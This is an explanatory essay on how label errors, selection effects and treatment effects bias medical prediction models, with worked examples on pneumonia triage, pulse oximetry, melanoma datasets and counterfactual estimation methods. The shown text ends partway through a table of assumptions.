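If two experts give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. Two radiologists who disagree about 20% of images must therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. The average could be much higher, because both may make the same mistake on images they agree about.

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

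κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two doctors agree on 70% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, and Fleiss' kappa measures it in larger groups.

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used ratings from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who each rated the same 60 cases drawn at random from the hospital's hourly patient records. Each case consisted of the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, blood oxygen, the oxygen concentration they were breathing, and their doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline. The consultants graded how ill each patient was from A (relatively stable) to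 E (severely unstable). Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383, which is "fair" on a common scale.

The doctors were senior and the task was deliberately simple, yet some used the scale quite differently. One gave a C to 3% of the cases and another to 37%. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since they had only six facts and could not see the patient, and doctors at the bedside might agree more. But annotators for many datasets work from this kind of partial record.

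The team then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Half were from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, so hospitals that trained their models on different consultants' ratings could get quite different advice.

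Fleiss' kappa for agreement between the models was 0.267 for the patients who died and 0.174 for those who left alive. Sylolypavan and colleagues also suggest from these figures that doctors agree more about who will die than about who can leave. That doesn't directly follow, because the figures compare models, and the consultants never saw the Swiss patients.

Agreement on labels depends heavily on the question. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, pathologists reviewed 1,555 labelled images of tissue from gastrointestinal cancers, and the kappa between their judgements and the original labels was 0.82. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite studies with a kappa of 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.085 for annotators identifying pneumonia from X-ray reports. The last figure suggests that programs misreading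 such reports are not the only source of label errors, since people also struggle to turn the reports into a yes or no.

### How errors change the share of positive labels

Suppose a label is 1 for patients recorded as having a disease and 0 for the others. Let p be the true share of patients with the disease. The false positive rate a is the share of healthy patients who get the label 1, and the false negative rate b is the share of ill patients who get the label 0. The positive labels come from the ill patients whom the test found and the healthy patients whom it wrongly flagged, so

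P(label = 1) = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 10% are ill, with a = 5% and b = 20%.

| | Label 1 | Label 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The dataset shows a rate of 12.5%. Only 5% of healthy patients got a positive label, but healthy patients so outnumber ill ones that more than a third of the positive labels (45 of 125) are wrong.

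Anyone who knows a and b can solve the equation for p:

p = (P(label = 1) − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here that gives (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.10, the true rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the same result in terms of sensitivity (1 − b) and specificity (1 − a). The method fails when a + b = 1, because ill and healthy patients are then equally likely to get a positive label and the labels carry no information about p.

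The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used. The team would estimate p at 13.5% if it believed that a was 2%, but at 3.6% if it believed that a was 10%. The rates have to be right for the patients in question, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* also states. A manufacturer's figures from healthy volunteers may not hold in an emergency department. The most reliable source is a random sample of the team's own patients who have had both the ordinary test and a much better one.

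The correction also gives only the number of ill patients, about 100 of the 1,000, and doesn't identify which 45 positive labels to delete or which 20 to add.

### Random and systematic error

In the simplest case, a and b are the same for every patient, whatever the patient's features. The formula then also holds for patients with any given features x, whose true risk is p(x):

P(label = 1 | x) = a + (1 − a − b) × p(x)

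With the error rates above, a model that fits the labels perfectly predicts 5% plus three quarters of the true risk, so a patient whose true risk is 50% gets a prediction of 42.5%. Patients stay in the right order as long as a + b is below 1, and a team that knows the two rates can convert the predictions back to true risks. The randomly miscoded deaths in the invented pneumonia example follow this formula, with a and b both at 10%. Correcting for the miscoding would still give only the risk under the care the patients received.

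With random label errors, a model needs more data to learn the same pattern. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) explain in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that a model may also predict the true condition better than its test score suggests, because the score counts a correct prediction as wrong when the label is wrong.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups, but doctors miss it more often in one of them.

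| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share with the disease | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate, a | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate, b | 20% | 50% |
| Share labelled as having the disease | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Estimate using the average b of 35% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Estimate using each group's own b | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these labels will learn that people in group B have a lower risk. If the test set has the same errors, the model will score well, and as Petersen and colleagues point out, nobody can detect the problem from the test set. Correcting both groups with the average error rate widens the false gap from 3 percentage points to 5, so an auditor needs a and b separately for each group that the errors might affect. The rates may also depend on the treatment a patient received, which complicates the correction.

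Petersen and colleagues give coronary microvascular dysfunction as an example of under-diagnosis. This disease of the heart's small blood vessels is often missed by doctors and is thought to affect mainly women. If a test fails to detect the disease, the patient's "healthy" label is a clear case of label bias. The classification is less clear if the doctor never suspected the disease and never ordered a test. Tal writes that labels usually reflect an actual state of affairs, such as the existence of a disease, which would make the untested patient's "healthy" label wrong. But he also writes that labels are not meant to be free of unjustified differences in whom doctors test.

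As with the pneumonia deaths, whether the untested patient's label is wrong depends on the intended label. If the intended label is "has the disease", the patient's label is wrong, and the team can estimate how often this happens by testing a random sample of people without a diagnosis. If it is "received the diagnosis", the label is correct, and the remaining problem is target specification bias. The first definition seems better wherever a good test exists, because the team can then measure part of the problem.

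### The case of pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen levels from how much gets through. It tends to give higher readings on darker skin. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports experiments on live pigs in which pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen, and the device's output weakened accordingly.

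The best measurements of the effect in patients come from Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five models that England's National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. In 24 intensive care units, staff took oximeter readings from 903 patients just before drawing arterial blood for a laboratory measurement, which gave 11,018 pairs of values. The researchers measured skin colour with an instrument instead of using ethnicity as a substitute, as many earlier studies had done.

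At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This small difference matters because treatment decisions depend on thresholds. The service told patients to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, the worst device read above 94% in 26.9% of cases for light-skinned patients and 62.2% for dark-skinned patients. False alarms were less common on dark skin. In the notation above, darker skin raises b and lowers a.

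The patients were critically ill, and poor blood flow to their fingers may have made the devices less accurate than they would be at home. Even so, the study shows how a small shift in a measurement can lead to a large difference in a yes-or-no label. The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy, which combines systematic and random error, showed no clear pattern across skin tones.

Suppose a dataset labels patients as having low oxygen if the recorded level is 92% or lower. All three patients below should get that label, but none does.

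| True level | Oximeter reading | Level in the record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 96% | Data acquisition error |
| 90% | 94% | 94% | Label bias |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | Both |

An auditor could find the nurse's typing mistake in the first patient's record by comparing it with the reading stored in the oximeter. The second patient's record matches the stored reading, so the same check would miss its error, and only a blood sample taken at the time would reveal it. The oximeter's errors also depend on skin colour, while typing mistakes are unlikely to. An auditor who checked only the typing could therefore find very few errors in a dataset where most of the missed cases of low oxygen are in dark-skinned patients.

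Data acquisition error is also called "measurement error", which is confusing because the oximeter's misreading is a measurement error in the ordinary sense but counts as label bias in Tal's scheme. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) uses "measurement bias" for both the oximeter's errors and wrong entries in health records, and treats labelling bias as one type of measurement bias. A developer who claims to have dealt with measurement error should therefore say whether anyone checked the device's accuracy or only looked for data entry mistakes.

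Many models use the oxygen level as a feature to predict something else, such as death. The misreading is then an error in the inputs, so correcting the labels will not remove it.

### What relabelling can fix

Having several people label each case works well against random errors. If three annotators are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five annotators, it is wrong 5.8% of the time. This improvement depends on the errors being independent. Averaging ten readings from the same oximeter on the same finger removes random fluctuations but not the effect of skin colour. Similarly, five doctors who have all learned to think of a disease as a man's disease will outvote a sixth who recognises it in a woman.

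A vote can also produce wrong labels when annotators differ in how carefully they apply a rule. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained one model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants and another on the majority vote of only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. On the Swiss records, the first model gave the right extreme grade (A for patients who left alive, E for those who died) in 25% of cases and the second in 44%. They recommend checking how well a model can learn each expert's ratings before combining them.

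That is a useful check for carelessness, but it doesn't measure correctness, since a model could perfectly learn the ratings of a consultant who gave every patient a C. The test was also rough, because the consultants were rating how ill patients were, not predicting death or discharge.

Adjudication, in which a senior expert settles disagreements, has a similar weakness. It can correct slips and misread instructions, but it replaces the group's errors with one person's. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that there is always a "super expert". Their evidence is indirect. They didn't know which consultants were more senior, so they checked whether models that better reproduced their own consultant's ratings also did better on the Swiss data, and found a moderate correlation of 0.51. Adjudicators also usually see only the cases where annotators disagreed, so they miss mistakes that every annotator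 made.

When experts have good reasons to differ, a single final label hides disagreement that a user may need to know about. Rafferty and Rajan recommend keeping uncertain findings labeled as uncertain. Keeping every annotator's answer goes further, and requires no extra labeling once the answers have been collected.

Relabelling with a better test is the only one of these methods that removes a shared systematic error. For oxygen, the better test uses a blood sample. Relabelling a whole dataset this way is often too expensive or invasive, but relabelling a random subset of each group is enough to estimate a and b.

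To save effort, teams often relabel only the cases that look suspicious. *CleanPatrick* measures how well programs can find such cases, and counts a label as an error if medically trained crowd workers judged the diagnosis "clearly wrong" for the picture. A program that does well on this benchmark will catch a photograph of acne labelled as melanoma, but it may miss the more dangerous mistake of labelling a melanoma as a harmless mole that looks much like it.

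If a team rechecks yes-or-no test labels only where they disagree with its model, every correction raises the model's score, because a prediction that was counted as wrong is now counted as right. Errors that the model shares with the labels go uncorrected. Rechecking a random sample of all test cases avoids this.

### Unrepresentative samples

As the skin-cancer example showed, Tal's label bias includes unrepresentative samples. He defines intended labels as those a dataset would have if people had collected it reliably from a representative group, so a dataset with far too many men departs from the intended labels even if every diagnosis is correct. Many other authors distinguish unrepresentative sampling from label bias. Petersen and colleagues discuss "sample selection biases" separately from label errors, and Kulkarni and Visweswaran use the term "representation bias".

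Tal's grouping makes sense for describing how a whole dataset differs from an ideal one, but the separate terms are more useful to someone who has to repair the dataset, because the remedies differ. Suppose a disease affects 10% of men and 4% of women, and a sample is 80% men. The sample shows a rate of 8.8%, although the rate in a population with equal numbers of men and women is 7%. Relabelling would not correct this, since no label is wrong. Giving the women's records more weight can bring the figure to 7%. If the women's labels were wrong, however, extra weight would only increase the effect of the errors.

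Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, built a tool that uses a small part of a dataset to estimate how hard each group's data are to learn from, then recommends either collecting more data or choosing a different label. They use "label bias" more broadly than Tal, to include a badly chosen outcome. For chest X-rays, the tool recommended more data, and doing so reduced the differences in AUC between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the disease. That is a large effect, but the labels in such collections are often wrong, and a smaller difference in AUC shows only that the model reproduces them more evenly across groups.

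More data does not always close a performance gap between groups. Petersen and colleagues describe a study in which a model trained only on X-rays of women still detected some diseases less well in women than in men, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the image. If that is the cause, women need better images or an additional test.

Reweighting works if the selection of patients into the sample depended only on features in the data, such as age and sex. If a hospital receives only the sickest pneumonia patients from the surrounding clinics, its 70-year-olds will die more often than 70-year-olds with pneumonia in general, and weighting by age will not correct that. The team would need records from the clinics, or at least some measure of how ill patients were when the clinics decided whom to send.

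## Finding the gap between correct labels and the target variable

A team can correct every label and still have a model that predicts the wrong quantity. To detect this, Tal recommends three questions that measurement specialists ask about their instruments. What do the labels in the data reflect? What are they intended to reflect? How does that intended quantity differ from the target variable, as the tool's users define it? He thinks researchers seldom ask the third question, perhaps because they believe the two are identical.

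### One cohort, from the target to the record

This hypothetical example shows what we can learn from each question. A hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. Doctors send most of the asthmatic patients to intensive care and most of the others to an ordinary ward.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in intensive care | 900 | 100 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 45 (5%) | 3 (3%) |
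| Patients on the ward | 100 | 900 |
| Deaths on the ward | 20 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
| All deaths | 65 (6.5%) | 93 (9.3%) |

The doctors want to know each patient's risk of death if treated on the ward, so they can decide who needs intensive care. Suppose that, within each group, the ward patients were as ill as the patients in intensive care. The target variable then averages 20% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the others. In a real hospital, the ward patients would probably be less ill, and estimating the ward risk from the data would require further assumptions.

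The intended label is whether the patient died within 30 days. But the hospital counts only deaths before discharge, and a fifth of 30-day deaths happen after discharge. Clerks then omit 5% of the remaining deaths when they enter the data.

| Step in the chain | With asthma | Without asthma | Error that enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable: risk of death on the ward | 20% | 10% | |
| Intended label: any death within 30 days | 6.5% | 9.3% | Target specification bias |
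| Actual label: death before discharge | 5.2% | 7.4% | Label bias |
| Recorded data | 4.9% | 7.1% | Data acquisition error |

An audit against patients' charts would find the deaths that clerks lost, and a death register would add those that occurred after discharge. Correcting both errors brings the figures back to 6.5% and 9.3%. The asthmatic patients still appear to be at lower risk, although their risk on the ward is twice that of the others.

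The repairs remove about three quarters of the gap between the recorded data and the target for patients without asthma (2.2 of 2.9 percentage points), but only about a tenth for asthmatic patients (1.6 of 15.1). They also widen the false difference between the groups, from about two points to almost three.

### The oracle test

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) propose a thought experiment called the oracle test. They were working on a tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will go into foster care within two years if staff investigate the report. In the test, we imagine an oracle that predicts this outcome without error for each child, and ask which concerns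 about the tool would remain.

Several concerns remained even with an oracle that could perfectly predict foster care placement. Placement is only a proxy for severe maltreatment, and it may be a closer proxy for some racial groups than for others. Staff also consider more than the risk of placement when they decide what to do. The oracle's predictions would not show why a child was heading for foster care, or whether helping the family could prevent it. The question of prevention is the closest to target specification bias, because it is about what would happen if people acted differently.

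In the invented cohort, an oracle for 30-day deaths would correctly identify all 158 patients who die. It would also predict that 935 asthmatic patients would survive, 855 of whom survived in intensive care. If doctors therefore treated all 935 on the ward, about 135 would die, assuming that anyone who died in intensive care would also have died on the ward. So a model with a perfect AUC of 1 could still be dangerous to use for this decision.

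An oracle that predicts the recorded data would reproduce the clerks' mistakes and leave out deaths after discharge, so the remaining concerns would come from a mixture of all three errors. An auditor can separate them by running the test twice, first with an oracle for the recorded data and then with one for the intended label. Any concern that disappears the second time comes from label bias or data acquisition error. A concern that remains both times still needs a closer look, because it may have nothing to do with the target variable, as with a wish for explanations.

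### An arrow from past decisions to the outcome

A causal diagram makes the search more systematic. It shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, provide a general diagram for decision tools, which for the pneumonia cohort has these arrows:

- asthma and other features → choice of ward or intensive care
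- asthma and other features → death or survival
- information missing from the records → both of the above
- choice of ward or intensive care → death or survival

The causal arrow to check for runs from past decisions to the outcome. There is no such arrow when a program estimates the nutritional content of food, because decisions about the food don't change what is in it. Guerdan and colleagues list four problems that can arise only when past decisions affect the outcome.

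| Problem | In the pneumonia cohort |
|---|---|
| Intervention effects | Intensive care saves patients who would have died on the ward |
| Selective labels | Nobody sees how a patient in intensive care would have fared on the ward |
| Selection bias | Doctors choose partly by asthma, so few ward patients have it |
| Confounding | Doctors may also choose by how breathless a patient looks, which the records leave out |

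They use "target variable bias" for these problems together with errors in measuring the outcome, so their term is much wider than Tal's.

To use the diagram, an auditor can list every treatment a patient might receive between the prediction and the outcome and ask, for each one, whether it could change the outcome and whether doctors gave it more often to some kinds of patients. A treatment that works creates a gap even if doctors give it evenly. If doctors had sent half of each group to intensive care, the death rates would have been 12.5% for patients with asthma and 6.5% for those without. The group with asthma would correctly have the higher rate, but both rates would be lower than the risk without intensive care. The order was reversed in the original cohort because doctors gave an effective treatment mainly to the patients at highest risk.

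The diagram doesn't show how big the gap is, but the earlier formula (share treated times benefit) gives a rough estimate. For the asthmatic patients, the gap is 90% of 15 points, or 13.5 points, which is too large to ignore. For a treatment that 2% of patients receive and that lowers their risk by one point, the gap would be 0.02 points.

### Why the usual checks miss it

More data from the same hospital gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 1,000 asthmatic patients, the 95% confidence interval around the 6.5% death rate runs from about 5.0% to 8.0%. With 100,000, it would run from about 6.3% to 6.7%, but the estimate would be no closer to the 20% that the doctors need. Tal compares this to a systematic error in a measuring instrument, which repeated measurements don't reduce.

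Choosing another label doesn't help if the same treatment affects it. Intensive care presumably prevents complications as well as deaths, so a model trained on complications would probably underestimate the asthmatic patients' risk too.

Generic fairness constraints have the same weakness, because they usually compare predictions with labels. One common constraint is calibration within each group, which means that predicted risks match the recorded rates. A model that predicts 6.5% for every asthmatic patient and 9.3% for everyone else satisfies it. Under constraints on error rates, a low predicted risk counts as correct for an asthmatic patient whom intensive care saved. A constraint that requires equal average predictions doesn't use the labels, but it would move both groups to about 7.9%, still less than half the asthmatic patients' risk on the ward. A difference between groups may prompt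 someone to look for its cause, but the constraint can't show which group's figure is wrong, or in which direction.

### What can reveal it

Interpretable models help because people can compare what a model has learned with what they know about medicine. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the type of model that made the asthma pattern visible in the real pneumonia data. This type of model adds up separate contributions from each feature and from pairs of features, and a person can look at each contribution on a graph.

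The same article suggests that an expert could set the asthma term to zero. In the invented cohort, the model would then predict the same risk for both groups. This is an improvement but still wrong, because patients with asthma are twice as likely to die on the ward as patients without it. Adding a feature for the care each patient received would help more, because the model could then learn that asthma raises the risk of death both in intensive care (from 3% to 5%) and on the ward (from 10% to 20%).

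This approach works only if a graph surprises someone. If doctors had sent only half of the asthmatic patients to intensive care, and still a tenth of the others, the death rates would have been 12.5% for asthmatic patients and 9.3% for the others. A graph showing that asthma raises the risk by about a third would look sensible to most doctors, even though asthma doubles the risk for patients treated on the ward. Reading the graphs therefore works well for finding reversed effects but poorly for finding weakened ones.

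Auditors can ask clinicians which patients they treat differently, then check the answers against the treatment records, so that they don't have to rely on a surprising result. They can also ask clinicians to estimate what would have happened under other care. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such estimates in a study of 2,497 people who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or because another crisis, such as organ failure, came first. At least three experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

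Two of the team's neural networks had almost the same AUC on the patients with known outcomes (0.882 and 0.884), but this similarity did not hold for their predictions on the other 1,429 patients. The first network learned only from known outcomes, and its predictions for these patients differed from the experts' average estimate by 41 percentage points on average. The second also learned from experts' estimates for other patients, and its predictions differed by 5 points.

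That doesn't make the second network better. It was far too pessimistic about patients with known outcomes, and its average squared error on them was 0.407, against 0.116 for the first network. Predicting 50% for everyone would have given an error of 0.25. The experts' estimates aren't ground truth either, and they may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw life support. A large disagreement between a model and the experts is a reason to investigate, but doesn't show which is right.

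Data from a site with different treatment practices can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patients but sends only 10% of those with asthma to intensive care. Its asthmatic patients will die at a rate of 18.5%, but a model from the first hospital will predict 6.5%, an error that would be hard to miss. In practice, the second hospital's patients might also be older or sicker, or its intensive care might be worse, so the auditor has to rule out other explanations. If the second hospital follows the same admission guidelines as the first, the comparison won't reveal the gap.

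Differences between doctors in one hospital can serve the same purpose if patients are assigned to doctors at random. Chouldechova and colleagues note that this assumption may be reasonable for bail judges, but not for the hotline staff in their study, who work in the same place and influence one another's decisions. Emergency doctors may be more like the hotline staff, since they often discuss difficult cases.

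### Labels that exist only for some patients

The hotline tool's developers also trained and tested it only on investigated reports, although staff were to use it on all reports. Staff had closed 52% of reports without an investigation, and for many of the children in those reports, nobody could observe the outcome that the tool predicts. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is visible only for people whom someone chose to investigate, test or treat.

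De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections such as reweighting the sample often fail, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, for example, there are no labels from such patients to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts decide consistently. As Guerdan and colleagues describe the method, the experts' decision becomes the label in those cases. This supplies the missing labels, but it also teaches the model any mistake that all the experts make.

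Selective labels can cause problems beyond reducing a model's accuracy. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming the diagnosis requires catheterisation, an invasive test in which doctors pass a catheter into the heart's arteries. They trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models' AUCs among catheterised patients were between 0.740 and 0.770.

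That label did not exist for 65,854 emergency visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test, so Schubert and colleagues instead checked who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The AUC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing. Patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events.

Their explanation is that some forms of the disease, such as unstable angina, can leave the ECG looking normal. Doctors tend to send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Catheterised patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have the disease. A model trained only on these patients' ECGs learns that a normal ECG is a sign of disease, which is false for people who weren't catheterised.

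Models trained on data from a hospital in Chongqing support this explanation. The team applied them to the same untested patients and, for each model, sorted the patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk. One model predicted fully or almost fully blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG. The share of patients who had an event rose from 2.7% in the group with the lowest predicted risk to 30.5% in the group with the highest. When the team used a model for unstable angina instead, the share fell from 34.3% in the lowest group to 5.7% in the highest.

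The evidence isn't conclusive, because a cardiovascular event is not the same as a missed diagnosis. Doctors may have decided against catheterising some frail patients with alarming ECGs because they thought it too risky, and those patients' deaths would produce part of the same reversal. Still, an auditor can copy the method by looking for a later outcome recorded for everyone, tested or not.

A missing test result differs from the unknown outcome of a treatment that was not given. An untested patient either has a blocked artery or doesn't, and catheterisation would have shown which. But if a patient survived in intensive care, no test can show whether they would have died on the ward.

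### Skin cancer

This difference helps identify the kind of error in the skin-cancer example. In Tal's version, biopsies are reliable but doctors diagnose Black patients later than white patients. *MST-AI* reports that melanoma had spread by the time of diagnosis in 34.1% of non-Hispanic Black patients in the United States, compared with 12.6% of non-Hispanic white patients. Slower diagnosis may not fully explain this gap. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* notes that acral lentiginous melanoma, a type with its own diagnostic difficulties, disproportionately affects people with darker skin.

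In *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), the label "benign" mostly reflects a doctor's decision not to do a biopsy. The dataset contains images of 401,059 skin lesions from 1,042 patients at seven clinics. Biopsies confirmed all 393 cancers, but 399,991 lesions have the label "benign" with no further diagnosis, generally because a dermatologist had seen them during a full skin examination and had not found them worrying.

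That decision is probably right in nearly every case, but there are so many of these lesions that even rare mistakes would matter. If one in 1,000 were cancerous, the dataset would contain about 400 missed cancers, more than its total of confirmed cancers. The dataset also does not record skin tone, so no one can check whether doctors missed more cancers on dark skin.

The labels are intended to show whether each lesion is cancerous, which is also what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to refer a patient. The intended label and the target variable therefore match. The biopsy decision affects what is recorded, but not whether cancer was present when the photograph was taken. For this use, then, the problem is missing labels, which Tal's scheme counts as label bias. Tal describes the target in counterfactual terms, as the diagnosis a patient would have received if diagnosis were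 equally reliable for everyone, but for a lesion that a patient has today, an accurate biopsy today would supply the answer.

How a team classifies the error affects what it does about it. A team that blames target specification bias may wrongly conclude that no better labels are possible. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* shows one way to collect them. Most of its contributors labelled a lesion benign without a biopsy only if experts agreed that it was benign or if it had shown no malignant change over at least six months. The missing early cancers of Black patients also exist in the actual world, and clinics could find more of them by examining more people sooner.

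Checking the untested lesions by biopsy would be harder. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen lesions all proved benign, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 such lesions are cancerous. Following patients through a cancer registry is cheaper and spares them the procedure, but a registry also misses cancers that no doctor has looked for. Stage at diagnosis and melanoma deaths are useful additional checks because they are harder to overlook.

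The assumption that biopsies are reliable is also doubtful for borderline cases. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which eight expert pathologists all agreed on only 53.5% of 792 suspicious lesions. Unanimity among eight people is a demanding standard, but they reached it for only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas. Some biopsy labels are therefore probably wrong, which is also label bias.

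The same tool does create target specification bias when a doctor uses it to decide whether to remove a lesion. The doctor may want to know whether the lesion would ever harm the patient if left alone, but doctors normally remove the melanomas they find, so the records rarely show this. Greco and colleagues report that diagnoses of melanoma in situ, the earliest stage, rose by 476% among Danish men and 357% among Danish women between 1999 and 2019. Biopsies also increased, while deaths from melanoma hardly changed. This suggests that many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, though better treatment could also have kept deaths down.

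Extra biopsies would make the labels more complete for the referral decision, but they would not show which cancers are dangerous. *Incidence of melanoma in situ among racial and ethnic minorities* found a sharp rise in these early diagnoses among non-white Americans, with no matching fall in invasive melanoma. The article suggests that closer surveillance explains part of the rise. If so, earlier diagnosis in these groups will find some cancers that need treatment and others that do not, and a biopsy will label both as melanoma.

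## Estimating outcomes under care that patients did not receive

In the invented pneumonia cohort, the asthmatic patients on the ward were as ill as those in intensive care, so their death rate matched the target, which is the death rate if all the asthmatic patients had been treated on the ward. In practice, doctors tend to send sicker patients to intensive care, so an analyst has to estimate how those patients would have fared on the ward.

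Suppose half of the 1,000 asthmatic patients have mild pneumonia and half have severe pneumonia, and that intensive care cuts the risk of death by three quarters in both groups. The deaths in the table are averages, so they include fractions.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Risk of death on the ward | 8% | 32% | 20% |
| Risk of death in intensive care | 2% | 8% | 5% |
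| Patients who stay on the ward | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Deaths on the ward | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 8.4 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The target is 20%, the share who would die if all 1,000 stayed on the ward. An ordinary model given only that a patient has asthma predicts about 6%, because 59.6 of the 1,000 died.

### Learning from the untreated patients

The simplest correction is to drop the intensive-care patients and fit the model to the 100 on the ward. This gives 12.8%, which is closer but still too low, because four in five of the ward patients had mild pneumonia, compared with half of the whole group.

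If the records include severity, the analyst can add it as a feature. The model then correctly predicts 8% for mild cases and 32% for severe ones. To get one figure for asthmatic patients in general, the analyst averages these predictions over all 1,000 patients, including the 900 who went to intensive care, which gives 20%. Epidemiologists call this standardisation. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) points out that it allows a tool to use fewer features than its developers had. A triage nurse may know that a patient has asthma long before anyone knows how severe the pneumonia is. The tool can then predict from asthma alone, even though the developers used severity to get the asthma figure right.

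Another option is to train on all 1,000 patients, with treatment as a feature, and set it to "ward" when predicting. The model then has ten times as many patients to learn from, although a simple regression usually fits a single treatment effect for everyone. If severity is not also a feature, this method fails in the same way as the last one. The model learns that 12.8% die on the ward and 5.2% in intensive care, so setting treatment to "ward" returns 12.8%.

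With real data, the estimated effect of a treatment can even have the wrong sign. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of two million English women to predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. For an imaginary 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, an ordinary model predicted a risk of 15.3% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% with them. A doctor who relied on this comparison would withhold the drugs, although trials show that they lower the risk. The likely reason for the error is that doctors had prescribed the drugs to women who were already at higher risk in ways the features did not capture.

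### Weighting by the chance of staying untreated

Inverse probability weighting also uses only the ward patients but counts some more heavily than others. The analyst first estimates each patient's chance of staying on the ward, given their features. Here that chance is 80/500, or 16%, for mild cases and 20/500, or 4%, for severe ones. The analyst then weights each ward patient by one divided by that chance.

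| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on the ward | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Weight of each | 6.25 | 25 | |
| Patients after weighting | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Deaths after weighting | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The weighted death rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. In symbols, with A = 0 for patients who stayed on the ward and X for their features,

E[Y(0)] = E[ I(A = 0) × Y / P(A = 0 | X) ]

where I(A = 0) is 1 for ward patients and 0 for everyone else. To build a prediction model, the analyst fits it to the ward patients with these weights, which most statistical software allows. Severity has to be in the weights but not in the finished tool.

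The correct method reduces precision, so its estimate of 20% is much less certain than a single figure suggests. One more death among the 20 severe patients would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%.

Boyer and colleagues used weighted data from 4,149 Americans to predict the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke without statins. They stopped counting people once they started a statin and gave more weight to similar people who did not. In a check that used the same kind of weights, a model built without them generally underestimated the risk. Because of this overlap, the check doesn't independently confirm that the weighted model was right.

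If nobody recorded severity, every asthmatic patient appears to have the same 10% chance of staying on the ward. Every ward patient then gets a weight of 10, and the estimate is again 12.8%, with nothing in the output to show that it is wrong.

### What has to be true

Fitting on the untreated, adding treatment as a feature and weighting all depend on the same assumptions.

| Assumption | Formal statement | What would break it here |
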